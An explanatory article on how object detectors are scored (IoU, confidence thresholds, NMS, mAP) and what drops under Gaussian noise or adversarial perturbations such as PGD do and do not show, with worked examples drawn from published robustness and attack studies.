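# Gaussian noise and adversarial perturbation as robustness tests for object detectors: what IoU and confidence drops do and do not show

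## What does an object detector output, and how is it scored and disturbed?

An object detector is a program that finds objects in an image and returns a list of rectangles, usually called boxes, each with a class ("car", "person", "dog") and a confidence score from 0 to 1. Nearly all current detectors are neural networks trained on photographs in which people have drawn the boxes and labeled their classes. Driver-assistance systems, surveillance cameras and robots rely on them. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) studies detectors that find the runway for a landing aircraft.

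The annotators' boxes and classes are the ground truth for training a detector, measuring how good it is, and testing its robustness. In a robustness test, researchers disturb the images, run the detector again and see what got worse. Common disturbances include Gaussian noise, which is random grain over the whole picture, and adversarial perturbations, which an algorithm computes to make the detector err and which are often too faint for a person to notice. Researchers usually report the results as drops, with less overlap between boxes and objects, lower confidence scores, and some objects missed or given a different class. How much a drop means depends on the steps between the pixels and the reported number.

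### From the image to a list of boxes

Given a photograph of a street with three parked cars, an object detector starts with a large, fixed number of candidate boxes spread over the whole picture, then discards nearly all of them. The first YOLO detector, introduced in *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015), lays a 7 × 7 grid over the image and predicts two boxes for each cell, 98 candidates in all. Its descendant YOLO26, described in *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), can produce 8,400.

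A typical candidate consists of four numbers that fix the rectangle, an objectness score (the probability that the rectangle contains any object) and a probability for each class the detector knows. Zouzou and colleagues multiply the objectness by the class probability to get the confidence score, so a candidate with objectness 0.95 and a "car" probability of 0.90 scores about 0.86. Redmon and colleagues trained their objectness number to match the overlap between the predicted box and the true one, so their score reflects both whether a car is present and how well the box fits. Some detectors have no objectness output, and their class score also indicates whether an object is present, as Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*. The same confidence score may therefore not measure the same thing in different detectors.

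The program then drops every box whose score is below a set confidence threshold. Several of the remaining boxes usually sit on the same car, a few pixels apart, so non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes the duplicates. It takes the highest-scoring box of a class, deletes the other boxes of that class that overlap it by more than a set amount, and repeats this with the highest-scoring box left until it has kept or deleted every box. The boxes it keeps are the detector's output. For the street, that should be three boxes, one per car.

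*Real-Time Oriented Object Detection Transformer in Remote Sensing Images* (2026) describes score thresholding before NMS, while Zouzou and colleagues run NMS first. The order affects speed but not the final list, provided both steps use the same score, because NMS removes a box only in favor of a higher-scoring one.

Where the cut-offs are set matters much more. *Benchmarking Vendor-Guided Optimizations on Edge NPUs* (2026) runs the same detector, YOLOv5m, with a confidence threshold of 0.001 to measure accuracy and 0.25 to measure speed. At 0.001 the list can run to 300 boxes per image, most of them low-confidence guesses that no braking system should act on. Evaluators keep them because average precision, the usual accuracy measure, takes them into account. The same network therefore has at least two possible outputs for the same photograph, and anyone running a robustness test has to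 choose one.

NMS adds some instability. Suppose two candidate boxes on the same car have scores of 0.81 and 0.80. A disturbance that raises the second score to 0.82 makes NMS keep the second box instead of the first, although neither box has moved. If the second box fits the car less well, the measured overlap falls.

*End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) introduced DETR, a transformer-based detector that does not need NMS. DETR has a fixed number of output slots, well above the number of objects in a normal photograph, and each slot yields either one object or "no object". Training pairs every ground-truth object with exactly one slot, choosing the pairing with the smallest total mismatch in class and position, and pushes all the other slots towards "no object". A second box on the same car therefore counts as an error during training, so the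 network learns to avoid duplicates.

YOLO26 can run with or without NMS. Its default branch skips NMS and outputs at most 300 detections. Its other branch produces 8,400 candidates, applies NMS, and is typically a little more accurate. According to Jocher and colleagues, most detectors built on convolutional networks, an older but still very common design, depend on NMS. DETR doesn't use NMS, so perturbations that work by disrupting NMS don't apply to it, but acting on its boxes still requires choosing a confidence threshold.

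### Measuring overlap

Intersection over union, or IoU, compares two boxes. It divides the area they share by the area they cover together:

IoU = area of intersection / area of union

Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that do not touch have an IoU of 0. Suppose the annotator's box around a car measures 100 × 100 pixels, and the detector's box is the same size but 20 pixels too far right and 10 pixels too low. The boxes overlap in an area of 80 × 90 = 7,200 pixels. Together they cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 7,200 = 12,800 pixels. The IoU is 7,200 / 12,800, or about 0.56, even though most people would call the detector's box a decent match.

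The same shift lowers IoU far more for a smaller car. If both boxes measure 40 × 40 pixels, they share 20 × 30 = 600 pixels of a combined 2,600, and the IoU is 0.23. Redmon and colleagues noted that their own training procedure treated errors in small and large boxes alike despite this difference.

### Matching, precision and recall

Scoring a detector requires matching its predictions to objects. *Probabilistic Object Detection* (2018) describes the standard method. For each class, the evaluation program goes through the predictions from highest to lowest confidence. It matches a prediction to a ground-truth object of that class if their IoU reaches a threshold, often 0.5, and the object is still unmatched.

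A prediction with a partner is a true positive (TP). A prediction without one is a false positive (FP), whether it lies on an empty stretch of road, fits its car too loosely or repeats a car that already has its match. An object left over at the end is a false negative (FN), or miss. A perfectly placed box on a car with the label "truck" counts twice against the detector, as a false positive for trucks and a miss for cars, which is one reason why telling error types apart takes extra work. Two ratios summarise the counts:

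Precision = TP / (TP + FP)

Recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Precision is the share of predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of objects the detector finds. Lowering the confidence threshold admits more predictions, so recall can only rise or stay the same, while precision may rise or fall. *Deep Learning for Generic Object Detection* (2018) therefore treats both as functions of the threshold, and varying the threshold traces a precision-recall curve.

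Average precision (AP) is the area under the precision-recall curve for one class. Evaluators first remove the curve's dips by replacing the precision at each recall level r with the highest precision at r or any higher recall. Zouzou and colleagues give the older method, which averages this adjusted precision over 11 recall levels (0, 0.1, ..., 1). The protocol of COCO, a public benchmark of photographs with 80 object categories, uses 101 levels, according to *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023).

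Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of the APs over all classes. mAP50 counts a match at an IoU of 0.5 or higher. The stricter mAP50-95 averages mAP over ten IoU thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. Nguyen and colleagues instead use AP for a figure already averaged over classes and mAP only for the average over IoU thresholds, so two papers that both report a fall in "mAP" may have measured different things.

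### Three cars, four predictions

Call the parked cars A, B and C. The detector returns four boxes of the class "car", one of which sits on a bus shelter. Ranked by confidence, and with a match threshold of 0.5, they look like this:

| Confidence | Best overlap with a car | Counts as | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | A, IoU 0.82 | true positive | 1/1 | 1/3 |
| 0.80 | none (bus shelter) | false positive | 1/2 | 1/3 |
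| 0.60 | B, IoU 0.56 | true positive | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 0.30 | C, IoU 0.72 | true positive | 3/4 | 3/3 |

The four boxes include a correct detection of each of the three cars and one false positive. The flattened precision is 1 up to a recall of 1/3 and 3/4 after that, because the last row has a precision of 3/4 at full recall, which is higher than the 2/3 in the row above. The area is 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 3/4, so AP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 is about 0.83.

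Raising the confidence threshold to 0.5, with the image and everything else unchanged, removes the box on car C. Recall then stops at two thirds, and the area under the precision-recall curve shrinks to 1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 2/3, or about 0.56.

Alternatively, keep all four boxes and raise the IoU threshold to 0.6. The box on car B, which is the shifted box from the IoU example, no longer qualifies. It turns into a false positive, car B turns into a miss, and AP falls to 0.5. At 0.75 the box on car C fails as well and AP is 1/3; from 0.85 upwards even car A's box fails and AP is 0. Averaging over the ten thresholds of mAP50-95 gives 0.38. The same four boxes thus earn 0.83 or 0.38 depending on how tight a fit the evaluator asks for. (With a single class, AP and mAP coincide.)

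### Two ways to disturb an image

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers. A 640 × 640 pixel colour image has three channels, red, green and blue, which makes 1,228,800 values, each usually between 0 and 255. We call this list x.

A Gaussian noise test replaces x with x + n. For every value in the list, the program independently draws a random number n from the normal distribution N(0, σ²), which has mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The noise changes about 68% of the values by less than σ and about 95% by less than 2σ. The program then clips the results to the valid pixel range, 0 to 255. Clipping darkens very bright areas on average, because a pure white pixel can only get darker, and it brightens very dark areas. Some papers scale pixel values to run from 0 to 1, and a σ of 0.1 on that scale equals 25.5 on the 0 to 255 scale.

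Gaussian noise does not depend on the detector or the image content. Each random draw produces a different pattern, with a slightly different effect on the predicted boxes.

An adversarial perturbation, written δ, depends on both. Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, define it through the detector's loss, the number that measures how far the output lies from the ground truth. Training adjusts the network's weights θ to make the loss small. An attack leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to make the loss large:

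maximise L(x + δ, θ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here y is the ground truth and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change that the attack may make. A detector's loss typically adds up terms for wrong classes, misplaced boxes and wrong objectness, and an attacker can target each term separately. For example, lowering objectness makes objects vanish from the output, and raising it produces detections of objects that are not there. To produce a particular wrong label, the attack can instead minimize the loss with respect to a false ground truth that the attacker chooses, as Nguyen and colleagues describe.

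The double bars in the formula stand for a norm, a way of measuring the size of δ. Most papers use the L2 or the L∞ norm. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so it reflects the total amount of change. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any value. With an L∞ budget of ε = 8, an attack can change every value in the image by up to 8 steps out of 255.

Whether two disturbances are equally large depends on the norm used to measure them. Gaussian noise with σ = 8 on the 640 × 640 picture has an L2 norm of about 8,870 before clipping, the same as a perturbation that moves every value by exactly 8. But the most extreme of the 1.2 million random draws will lie around five standard deviations out, so the L∞ norm of the noise is near 40, five times that of the perturbation. Matching σ to ε therefore gives the two the same L2 norm but very different L∞ norms.

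Papers differ in what ε limits. Winter and colleagues compared three published attacks. In EBAD, which combines several models to compute its perturbation, ε strictly bounds the total change to the image. In CAA, which exploits the tendency of certain objects to appear together, ε limits each step of the computation but not the total. OSFD, which distorts the features that a network extracts from the image, produced a perturbation with an L∞ norm of 7 when run with ε = 5.

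Attacks mostly use the gradient, as training does, to find a δ that raises the loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image has one entry for every pixel value. The sign of an entry shows whether raising that value would raise or lower the loss, and its size shows how strongly. A single gradient step moves all the values, each in the direction that raises the loss. Under an L∞ budget, every value can change by the full budget because the norm depends only on the largest change.

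A single large step can go wrong because the gradient describes the loss only near the current image. Projected gradient descent (PGD) instead takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient after each. If a step takes δ outside the budget, PGD projects it back to the nearest point inside. For L∞, this means reducing any change larger than ε to ε; for L2, it means scaling down the whole of δ until its length is ε. The attack is called descent because raising the loss is the same as descending on its negative. Nguyen and colleagues note that iterative attacks like this usually take more time and resources than one-shot attacks but may be more effective.

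PGD is a local search, so it may not find the perturbation that maximizes the loss within the budget. The damage it does is therefore a lower bound on the damage the budget permits, and a detector may show no damage only because the search was weak. PGD also raises the loss rather than directly lowering average precision (AP). Redmon and colleagues conceded that their training loss does not match AP perfectly, so an attack that raises the loss need not lower AP.

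Computing δ this way requires the gradient of the detector under test. An attack with full access to the detector is called a white-box attack. An attacker without that access can compute δ on a different model and try it on the target, which is called a transfer attack.

### What does a drop license?

A robustness test measures the difference in a detector's IoU, confidence or mAP between clean and disturbed images. The question is what we can conclude from this difference about the detector and the disturbance.

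In the street example, suppose a disturbance halves all four confidence scores but leaves the boxes unchanged. Mean confidence drops by 50%, but if the evaluator keeps all the boxes, AP stays at 0.83 because it depends only on how the scores rank the boxes, and that ranking has not changed. With a confidence threshold of 0.25, the detector misses car C, and with a threshold of 0.5, no boxes remain and it misses all three cars. *Beyond the Survey* (2026) notes that programs that follow objects through video often use one fixed confidence threshold, so AP is less informative about them because it covers the whole range of thresholds.

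A drop in IoU is also a poor guide to the change in AP. If the IoU of car A's box falls from 0.82 to 0.60, AP at the 0.5 threshold does not change. But if the IoU of car B's box falls from 0.56 to 0.49, about a third as much, AP falls from 0.83 to 0.50 because car B no longer counts as detected.

A drop under Gaussian noise measures the average effect of random draws at one σ, whereas a drop under PGD measures the worst effect that one search found within one budget under one norm. A detector can do well on either test and badly on the other. Papers that report only one number usually give the confidence threshold, the IoU threshold and the meaning of ε in an appendix.

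## What does a fall in IoU show?

A fall in IoU shows that the predicted boxes fit their reference boxes less well than before. It does not show how far or in which direction a box moved, and sometimes no box has moved.

### The same shift costs a small box more

Suppose a predicted box has the right size but sits d pixels too far to one side. If the box is w pixels wide, the part it shares with the true box is w − d pixels wide, and the two boxes together span w + d pixels. The heights cancel, so

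IoU = (w − d) / (w + d)

Shifting a perfectly placed box 10 pixels horizontally lowers its IoU from 1 to 0.82 (90/110) if the box is 100 × 100 pixels, and to 0.33 (10/30) if it is 20 × 20. With a match threshold of 0.5, only the larger object counts as found.

Only the ratio of d to w matters, so the error that a threshold allows shrinks in proportion to the box:

| Box width | IoU after a 10-pixel shift | Largest shift that passes 0.5 | Largest shift that passes 0.75 | Largest shift that passes 0.95 |
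|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 pixels | 0.82 | 33 pixels | 14 pixels | 2.6 pixels |
| 50 pixels | 0.67 | 17 pixels | 7 pixels | 1.3 pixels |
| 20 pixels | 0.33 | 6.7 pixels | 2.9 pixels | 0.5 pixels |

At the strictest threshold in mAP50-95, a 20-pixel box must be accurate to within half a pixel, and the ground-truth boxes are probably less accurate than that. In *Search-Based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software*, Isaku, Sartaj and colleagues (2026) allow a 5-pixel margin around the annotated boxes in photographs of laptop screws to account for imprecise annotation.

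If a disturbance moved every box by the same number of pixels, IoU would fall much more on a dataset of distant pedestrians than on one of parked cars. Knowing whether real disturbances move small boxes by as many pixels as large ones would require measuring the pixel errors themselves.

Scoring small boxes this way is arguably reasonable, since 10 pixels is half the width of a 20-pixel object. But Kondo, Ukita and colleagues (2025), who ran a contest in tracking birds filmed from drones, argue in *MVA 2025 Small Multi-Object Tracking for Spotting Birds Challenge* that a correct center matters more than a tight fit for very small objects. Most of the birds cover fewer than 32 × 32 pixels. They give the example of a 16-pixel box that sits 8 pixels too far to one side, and put its IoU at 0.5. That figure is the overlap divided by the area of one box. Dividing by the union gives 8/24, or 0.33,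 which strengthens their argument.

They also object that IoU is zero for every box that does not overlap the object, whether the box lies just beside it or on the far side of the image. In a robustness test, once a box no longer overlaps its object, a stronger disturbance cannot lower its IoU further.

Kondo and colleagues replace IoU with Dot Distance, e^(−D/S). D is the distance between the centers of the two boxes, and S is the square root of the average box area in the dataset. With S = 16 pixels, an error of 8 pixels scores 0.61. A horizontal error of 16 pixels scores 0.37, although the IoU of two 16-pixel boxes that far apart is 0.

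Dot Distance also has limitations. S is the same for every object, so an 8-pixel error in the center's position lowers the score of a large box as much as that of a small one. D depends only on the centers, so a box that shrinks to half its height around the same center still gets a perfect score. Dot Distance would therefore miss an attack that shrinks boxes without moving their centers.

Studies of infrared images, where a target may be a few bright pixels, often count a target as found if the predicted center lies within a fixed distance of the true center, for example 3 pixels, according to the survey *Deep learning based infrared small object segmentation* (2025). *Small Object Detection in Complex Backgrounds with Multi-Scale Attention* (2026) reports ordinary AP alongside a version based on SAFit, a weighted combination of IoU and the normalized Wasserstein distance. The Wasserstein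 distance term reflects differences in position and size, and it does not drop to zero when the boxes no longer overlap. The paper's detector reaches an AP of 40.1 under SAFit, which is not comparable with an IoU-based AP because the two count matches differently.

### Too short and too tall

A box with the right width has an IoU of 0.5 if it is half as tall as the object and lies inside the true box, or if it is twice as tall and contains the true box. The difference between these two errors matters to any program that estimates distance from box height.

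Take a car 1.5 meters tall and 30 meters away, seen by a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels. It appears 1,000 × 1.5 / 30 = 50 pixels tall. A simple distance estimate turns this around:

distance = focal length × real height / box height

Suppose a car estimates distance from the height of a detected box, and the correct box is 50 pixels high, which gives 30 meters. A 25-pixel box gives 60 meters, which could make the car brake too late, and a 100-pixel box gives 15 meters, which could make it brake for no reason. If they are otherwise aligned with the correct box and have the same width, both boxes have an IoU of 0.5. A box of the right size that sits a third of its width too far to the left also has an IoU of 0.5, but its distance estimate is still 30 meters.

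The match threshold misses some dangerous cases. A box with 60% of the true height has an IoU of 0.6, so it still counts as a correct detection and mAP50 does not change. But a distance estimate based on box height would place an object 30 meters away at 50 meters. *ShrinkBox* (2025), an attack on driver-assistance detectors, also shrinks boxes. mAP50-95 would fall, because a box with an IoU of 0.6 passes only three of its ten thresholds, but it would fall just as much for a box that was too tall and had the same IoU.

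*Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports errors of position, size and orientation separately for each attacked detector. The detectors fit three-dimensional boxes to points in space recorded by LiDAR, a laser scanner. The paper's reason for separating the errors is that a box with a high IoU may still be shifted, wrongly scaled or rotated.

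In *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026), a fixed camouflage pattern displaces a vehicle's three-dimensional box by at most 0.70 meters, and the driving software that uses the detector's output brakes hard in up to 66.7% of cases. For a car 4.5 meters long and 1.8 meters wide, seen from above, a 0.70-meter displacement gives an IoU of 0.73 if the box slides along the car and 0.44 if it slides sideways. An evaluator with a threshold of 0.5 would accept the first box and reject the second, regardless of which one made the software brake.

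### Which objects enter the average

Papers usually report the mean IoU over many objects, which depends on how the evaluator counts objects the detector misses. Suppose a detector finds ten objects, each with an IoU of 0.85. After a perturbation, it misses four and finds the other six, each with an IoU of 0.88. The mean over matched boxes rises from 0.85 to 0.88, but if the evaluator counts each missed object as zero, the mean falls to 5.28/10, or 0.53.

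The rise can happen without any box improving. Say the six survivors started at 0.90 and the other four at 0.775, which also gives a mean of 0.85. If every survivor slips to 0.88, the mean over matched boxes still goes up, because the four worst boxes are no longer in it. This survivor bias is likely to be common in robustness tests, since the objects the detector loses first are often small or half hidden, and their boxes tend to fit loosely to begin with.

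The match threshold adds to the bias. If a box needs an IoU of 0.5 to count as matched, the mean over matched boxes cannot fall below 0.5, however strong the disturbance. A box whose IoU falls from 0.55 to 0.45 is no longer counted, which raises the mean.

The mean with zeros avoids this, but it is the product of the share of objects found and the mean IoU over matched boxes, here 0.6 × 0.88 ≈ 0.53. A detector that still found all ten objects, each with a loose box at 0.53, would get the same result. Reporting the share of objects found next to either mean would distinguish these cases.

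*MedForge* (2026) reports an average IoU that covers only successful detections. Its model flags manipulated medical images and draws a box around the altered region. The mean IoU of these boxes is about 0.32 and the median 0.25, over 20,000 images that the model correctly recognized as fakes. These figures exclude the fakes that the model classified as genuine.

That paper reports IoU because its training procedure rewards the model for covering the altered region, and a box around the whole image would cover it completely. An oversized box lowers IoU by making the union larger.

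For programs that mark individual pixels instead of drawing boxes, *Rethinking Evaluation of Infrared Small Target Detection* (2025) describes two ways to compute IoU over a set of images: dividing the total shared pixels across all images by the total of their unions, or computing an IoU for each image and averaging those. If one image has a large target with a union of 10,000 pixels and an IoU of 0.9, and another has a small target with a union of 100 pixels and an IoU of 0.2, the pooled figure is 9,020/10,100, or 0.89, and the average is 0.55. A perturbation that ruins only the small targets would barely change the pooled figure.

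### When a wrong label reads as zero overlap

Isaku and colleagues count a missed object as an IoU of zero. They tested three YOLO detectors that find screws for a laptop-refurbishing robot at the Danish Technological Institute. Their program, PROBE, adds a soft-edged patch of color to a photograph and searches for patches that lower the detector's confidence and IoU while staying small and faint. To compute the IoU objective, the program takes the highest IoU of any predicted box of the same class for each annotated object, or zero if there is no such box, and averages these values over all the objects.

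Because of the same-class condition, the objective also responds to wrong labels. Suppose a patch makes the detector label a screw as "noscrew", another class in the dataset, but the box doesn't move and its IoU is still 0.92. The object no longer has a "screw" box, so its IoU counts as 0, as if the detector had missed it.

In the experiment, wrong labels were the most frequent failure for two of the three detectors, at about 7.2 and 5.7 per image in each run of forty patches. Misplaced boxes averaged less than one per image for the first of these detectors. A low IoU objective for those two probably reflects wrong labels more than misplaced boxes. For the third detector, which failed least often, misplaced boxes were the most frequent failure, at about 2.7 per image.

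An evaluator who cares only about placement can match boxes by overlap and ignore the class. The screw in the example then keeps its IoU of 0.92, and the evaluator counts the wrong label separately.

### Overlap with which box?

All of these figures use the ground truth as the reference. A test can instead compare the detector's boxes on the disturbed image with its boxes on the clean image, which needs no annotation and so works on any footage. *NumbOD* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines the aim of its attack as making the output on the disturbed image differ from the output on the clean one, but measures the damage by mAP against the ground truth.

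When the clean prediction is the reference, IoU starts at 1 for every box and measures change rather than error. The test leaves out any object that the detector missed on the clean image. It also treats the false box on the bus shelter in the street example as correct, so a disturbance that removes this box lowers the score even though the output has improved.

IoU with the ground truth can stay the same or rise while IoU with the clean prediction falls. Suppose a 100-pixel-wide box sits 10 pixels too far left on the clean image and 10 pixels too far right on the disturbed one. Its IoU with the ground truth is 0.82 both times, so a test based on annotations shows no change, but its IoU with the clean prediction is 80/120, or 0.67. If the disturbance instead moved the box exactly onto the object, IoU with the ground truth would rise to 1 and IoU with the clean prediction would be 0.82.

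For patches that caused no outright failure, Isaku and colleagues measured the absolute difference between the IoU with the ground truth before and after the patch. In their example, a screw's IoU goes from 0.92 to 0.78 and the screw still counts as correctly detected. They treat a difference above 0.05 as a violation, and found violations for 10.5%, 17.5% and 0.02% of the non-failing patches on the three detectors. A count of failures would miss this instability. But because the difference is absolute, a patch that improves a box from 0.78 to 0.92 also counts as a violation. A box that jumps from one side of its screw to the other may not count, since its IoU can stay nearly the same.

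When an attacker wants a box in a particular place, IoU can be measured against a third reference, the false box the attacker chose. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) measures the detected box's IoU this way in attacks on cars that share sensor data with one another, so a rise in IoU means that the attack worked. In a test where the cars ran different models, this IoU rose in 95.9% of cases and exceeded 0.5 in 87.5%. IoU with the ground truth would fall if the attack succeeded, but it would also fall if the box merely drifted somewhere else.

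### When a worse box replaces a better one

IoU can also fall while every candidate box stays where it is, because a change in the scores can make NMS keep a different box. ShiftAttack (Li et al., 2024) causes this deliberately. According to Winter and colleagues, its perturbation raises the scores of candidates that overlap the object poorly, so that they displace better ones, leading to misplaced boxes and missed objects.

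Suppose a detector proposes two boxes for a car 100 pixels wide. Box A sits 8 pixels too far right, with an IoU of 0.85 and a score of 0.90. Box B sits 38 pixels too far right, with an IoU of 0.45 and a score of 0.30. The two boxes overlap each other with an IoU of 0.54, so if NMS removes boxes that overlap by more than 0.5, it keeps only the higher-scoring one, which is A on the clean image. If a perturbation raises B's score to 0.95, NMS keeps B and deletes A, and the reported IoU falls from 0.85 to 0.45. With a match threshold of 0.5, the evaluation records a miss and a false positive, although the detector still produced box A and gave it the same score as before.

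Li and colleagues count an attack on an object as successful if no correct box remains but a box with the right label still overlaps the object. Objects the detector misses entirely do not count, so this measure separates misplacement from disappearance better than mean IoU can. They tested ShiftAttack on COCO and on Pascal VOC, an older photograph benchmark, with several families of detectors, including a transformer-based group. In Winter and colleagues' classification, that group contains both DETR-type detectors, which have no NMS to exploit, and detectors that only use a transformer to extract features, so the classification does not establish whether the attack works without NMS.

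Most strong attacks do not isolate localization in this way. NumbOD pushes the predicted boxes towards a corner of the image and lowers the scores of the correct classes. On COCO it reduced the mAP50 of Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, from 51.0 to 0.4, and its mAP75, which requires an IoU of 0.75, from 34.7 to 0.1. These two results cannot show how much of the drop comes from the displaced boxes.

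Some evidence suggests that it is harder to make a detector fail by displacing its boxes alone. *You Cannot Easily Catch Me* (2021) used adversarial patches, which alter one confined area of the image, and found that pushing a box sideways took a larger patch than changing the object's class. In a pilot for *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), optimizing for IoU alone lowered IoU only to about 0.6 and left the object detectable. Both results come from patches, and perturbations spread over the whole image may behave differently.

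## What does a fall in confidence show?

A fall in confidence shows that the detector gave its boxes lower scores after the disturbance. It may still find every object, or it may now miss most of them. To know which, one has to look at how the detector computes its scores and how the evaluator uses them.

### What the score stands for

Some detectors compute confidence by multiplying objectness by class probability, so a fall in confidence alone does not show which of the two fell. Suppose a disturbance lowers a car's score from 0.86 to 0.54. If the objectness fell from 0.95 to 0.60, the detector now gives a lower probability that anything is there. If the class probability fell from 0.90 to 0.57, the detector gives the same probability as before that something is there but a lower probability that it is a car, and it may be close to giving the car a wrong label.

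In a detector whose training ties the score to IoU, the score can also fall because the box fits less tightly. Oksuz, Joy and Dokania (2023), in *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration*, note that many recent detectors combine the class score with an estimate of how well the box fits.

Detectors also differ in whether their class scores depend on each other. Faster R-CNN uses a softmax, which makes the probabilities of all classes and "background" add up to 1, so the score for "truck" can rise only if another score falls. The single-stage detector ATSS scores each class separately with a sigmoid, so "car" and "truck" can both score high for the same box.

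For these reasons, the confidence scores of two models are not on the same scale. Oksuz and colleagues found the confidence threshold that gives each detector its lowest localisation-recall-precision error (LRP) on COCO, a measure that combines misses, false positives and loosely fitting boxes. The best threshold was about 0.30 for ATSS and 0.70 for Faster R-CNN. Both settings left about six boxes per image, close to the average of 7.3 annotated objects. A box that falls from 0.65 to 0.40 therefore stays above the best threshold for ATSS, but for Faster R-CNN it was already below the threshold on the clean image. If a table lists a mean confidence drop of 0.25 for both models, readers can infer little from it about which model is more robust.

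### Crossing the threshold

Once the evaluator has fixed a threshold, a drop in an object's score changes the output only if the score crosses that threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, an object whose score falls from 0.90 to 0.55 stays in the output, while one whose score falls from 0.52 to 0.48 disappears. An average drop of 0.35 can therefore leave every object detected, while an average drop of 0.04 can cause the detector to miss them all.

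Moving the threshold to 0.6 reverses the result. The detector now loses all ten objects that fell from 0.90 to 0.55. The ten that started at 0.52 were already missing from the clean output, so the disturbance removes none of them.

A detection is lost when an object's confidence score falls by more than the gap between its clean score and the threshold. The mean drop does not show whether this happened, but a plot of the scores before and after the disturbance would.

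### AP depends on the order of the scores

As the street example showed, halving every score leaves AP unchanged as long as the evaluator keeps every box.

In *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues (2024) applied Platt scaling to Deformable DETR, a relative of DETR. Platt scaling passes every score through the same increasing function. The scores' error on one measure of reliability, explained below, fell from 12.8% to 0.9%, while AP stayed at 44.1.

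Real disturbances rarely lower all scores alike. The four boxes of the street example show what happens when only one score moves:

| Change to the scores | Mean confidence of the four boxes | AP at IoU 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| every score halves | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| car A falls from 0.92 to 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| bus shelter rises from 0.80 to 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| bus shelter falls from 0.80 to 0.20 | 0.51 | 1.00 |

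In the last two rows, mean confidence and AP move in opposite directions. The box on the bus shelter is a false positive, so the detector does better when that box's score falls and worse when it rises.

AP also ranks the boxes of all test images together. If noise lowers scores more in dark photographs than in bright ones, correct boxes from the dark images can drop below false ones from the bright images. AP then falls even though the order within each image stays the same.

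### How the mean misleads

Papers often average confidence over the boxes that score above the threshold. As with IoU over matched boxes, this average can rise even when every score falls. For example, five boxes that score 0.95, 0.90, 0.60, 0.55 and 0.55 have a mean of 0.71. If a disturbance lowers each score by 0.08, only three boxes stay above a threshold of 0.5. They score 0.87, 0.82 and 0.52, so the mean rises to 0.74.

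Averaging over every box, however low its score, creates a different problem, because weak guesses dominate the average. ATSS returns about 86 boxes per COCO image after post-processing, more than ten times the number of objects, and most of them are weak guesses. Oksuz and colleagues found this problem when computing one uncertainty value per image to separate images with familiar objects from images without any. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen familiar one, so guessing scores 50%. For Faster R-CNN, averaging over all boxes gave an AUROC of 84.1%, and averaging over only the three most confident boxes gave 94.1%.

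A class flip may not lower the reported confidence. Suppose a box on a car has a "car" score of 0.85 and a "truck" score of 0.10, and an attack changes them to 0.05 and 0.90. A detector usually reports the highest class score, so its reported confidence rises from 0.85 to 0.90, and a test that measures only the change in reported confidence would count this as an improvement. Recording the score of the true class at that position would show a fall of 0.80, but this requires access to the class scores that the detector normally discards.

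### An attack that works at 0.50 and not at 0.25

*Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (Phuc, Vuong and colleagues, 2024) shows how much the judgment of an attack's success can depend on the threshold. The white-box attack raises the detector's total loss (position, objectness and class) over many steps, changing only the pixels inside the boxes the detector currently predicts.

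An attack on YOLOv8 perturbed a photograph in which the objects' boxes do not overlap. After 90 steps, the detector found nothing at a confidence threshold of 0.50. At 0.25 it still returned boxes for the same image, so their scores must have been between the two thresholds. From about the 75th step, the boxes were inaccurate, and the detector named wrong objects before it stopped finding any at 0.50. A tester would therefore report that the attack removed every object at 0.50 but caused wrong detections at 0.25.

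In another photograph, an orange lies inside a person's bounding box, and the attack needed about 580 steps to remove every detection at a confidence threshold of 0.50. Two photographs illustrate the effect but cannot show how common it is. Phuc and colleagues also measured how much they had to distort images to succeed 97% of the time against YOLOv8 models of five sizes, and found that a lower threshold required more distortion.

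The attack stops as soon as the output is empty. If the stopping rule uses a confidence threshold of 0.50, the attack does not push scores much below that. Boxes that remain at a threshold of 0.25 therefore do not prove that the detector would withstand an attack aimed at that threshold. A fair test would rerun the attack with the stopping threshold set to 0.25.

The paper's accuracy figures also depend on the confidence threshold, which it sets at 0.50 when computing mAP. An attack computed on YOLOv8x, the largest of the five models, lowers that model's mAP on COCO from 40.02 to 0.05. A correct box that scores 0.49 after the attack counts as missing, so the drop does not show how many objects the detector still ranked above its false detections.

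### Does 0.9 mean nine in ten?

Calibration gives a confidence score a fixed meaning. In *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection*, Küppers, Kronenberger and colleagues (2020) call a detector calibrated if, out of 100 detections with a confidence of 0.9, 90 are true positives. They use precision because a missed object has no box and therefore no score, so this kind of calibration does not account for missed objects.

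To measure how far a detector is from this ideal, they introduced the detection expected calibration error (D-ECE). It sorts the detections into bins by confidence and compares each bin's mean confidence with its precision:

D-ECE = sum over all bins of (share of detections in the bin) × |precision − mean confidence|

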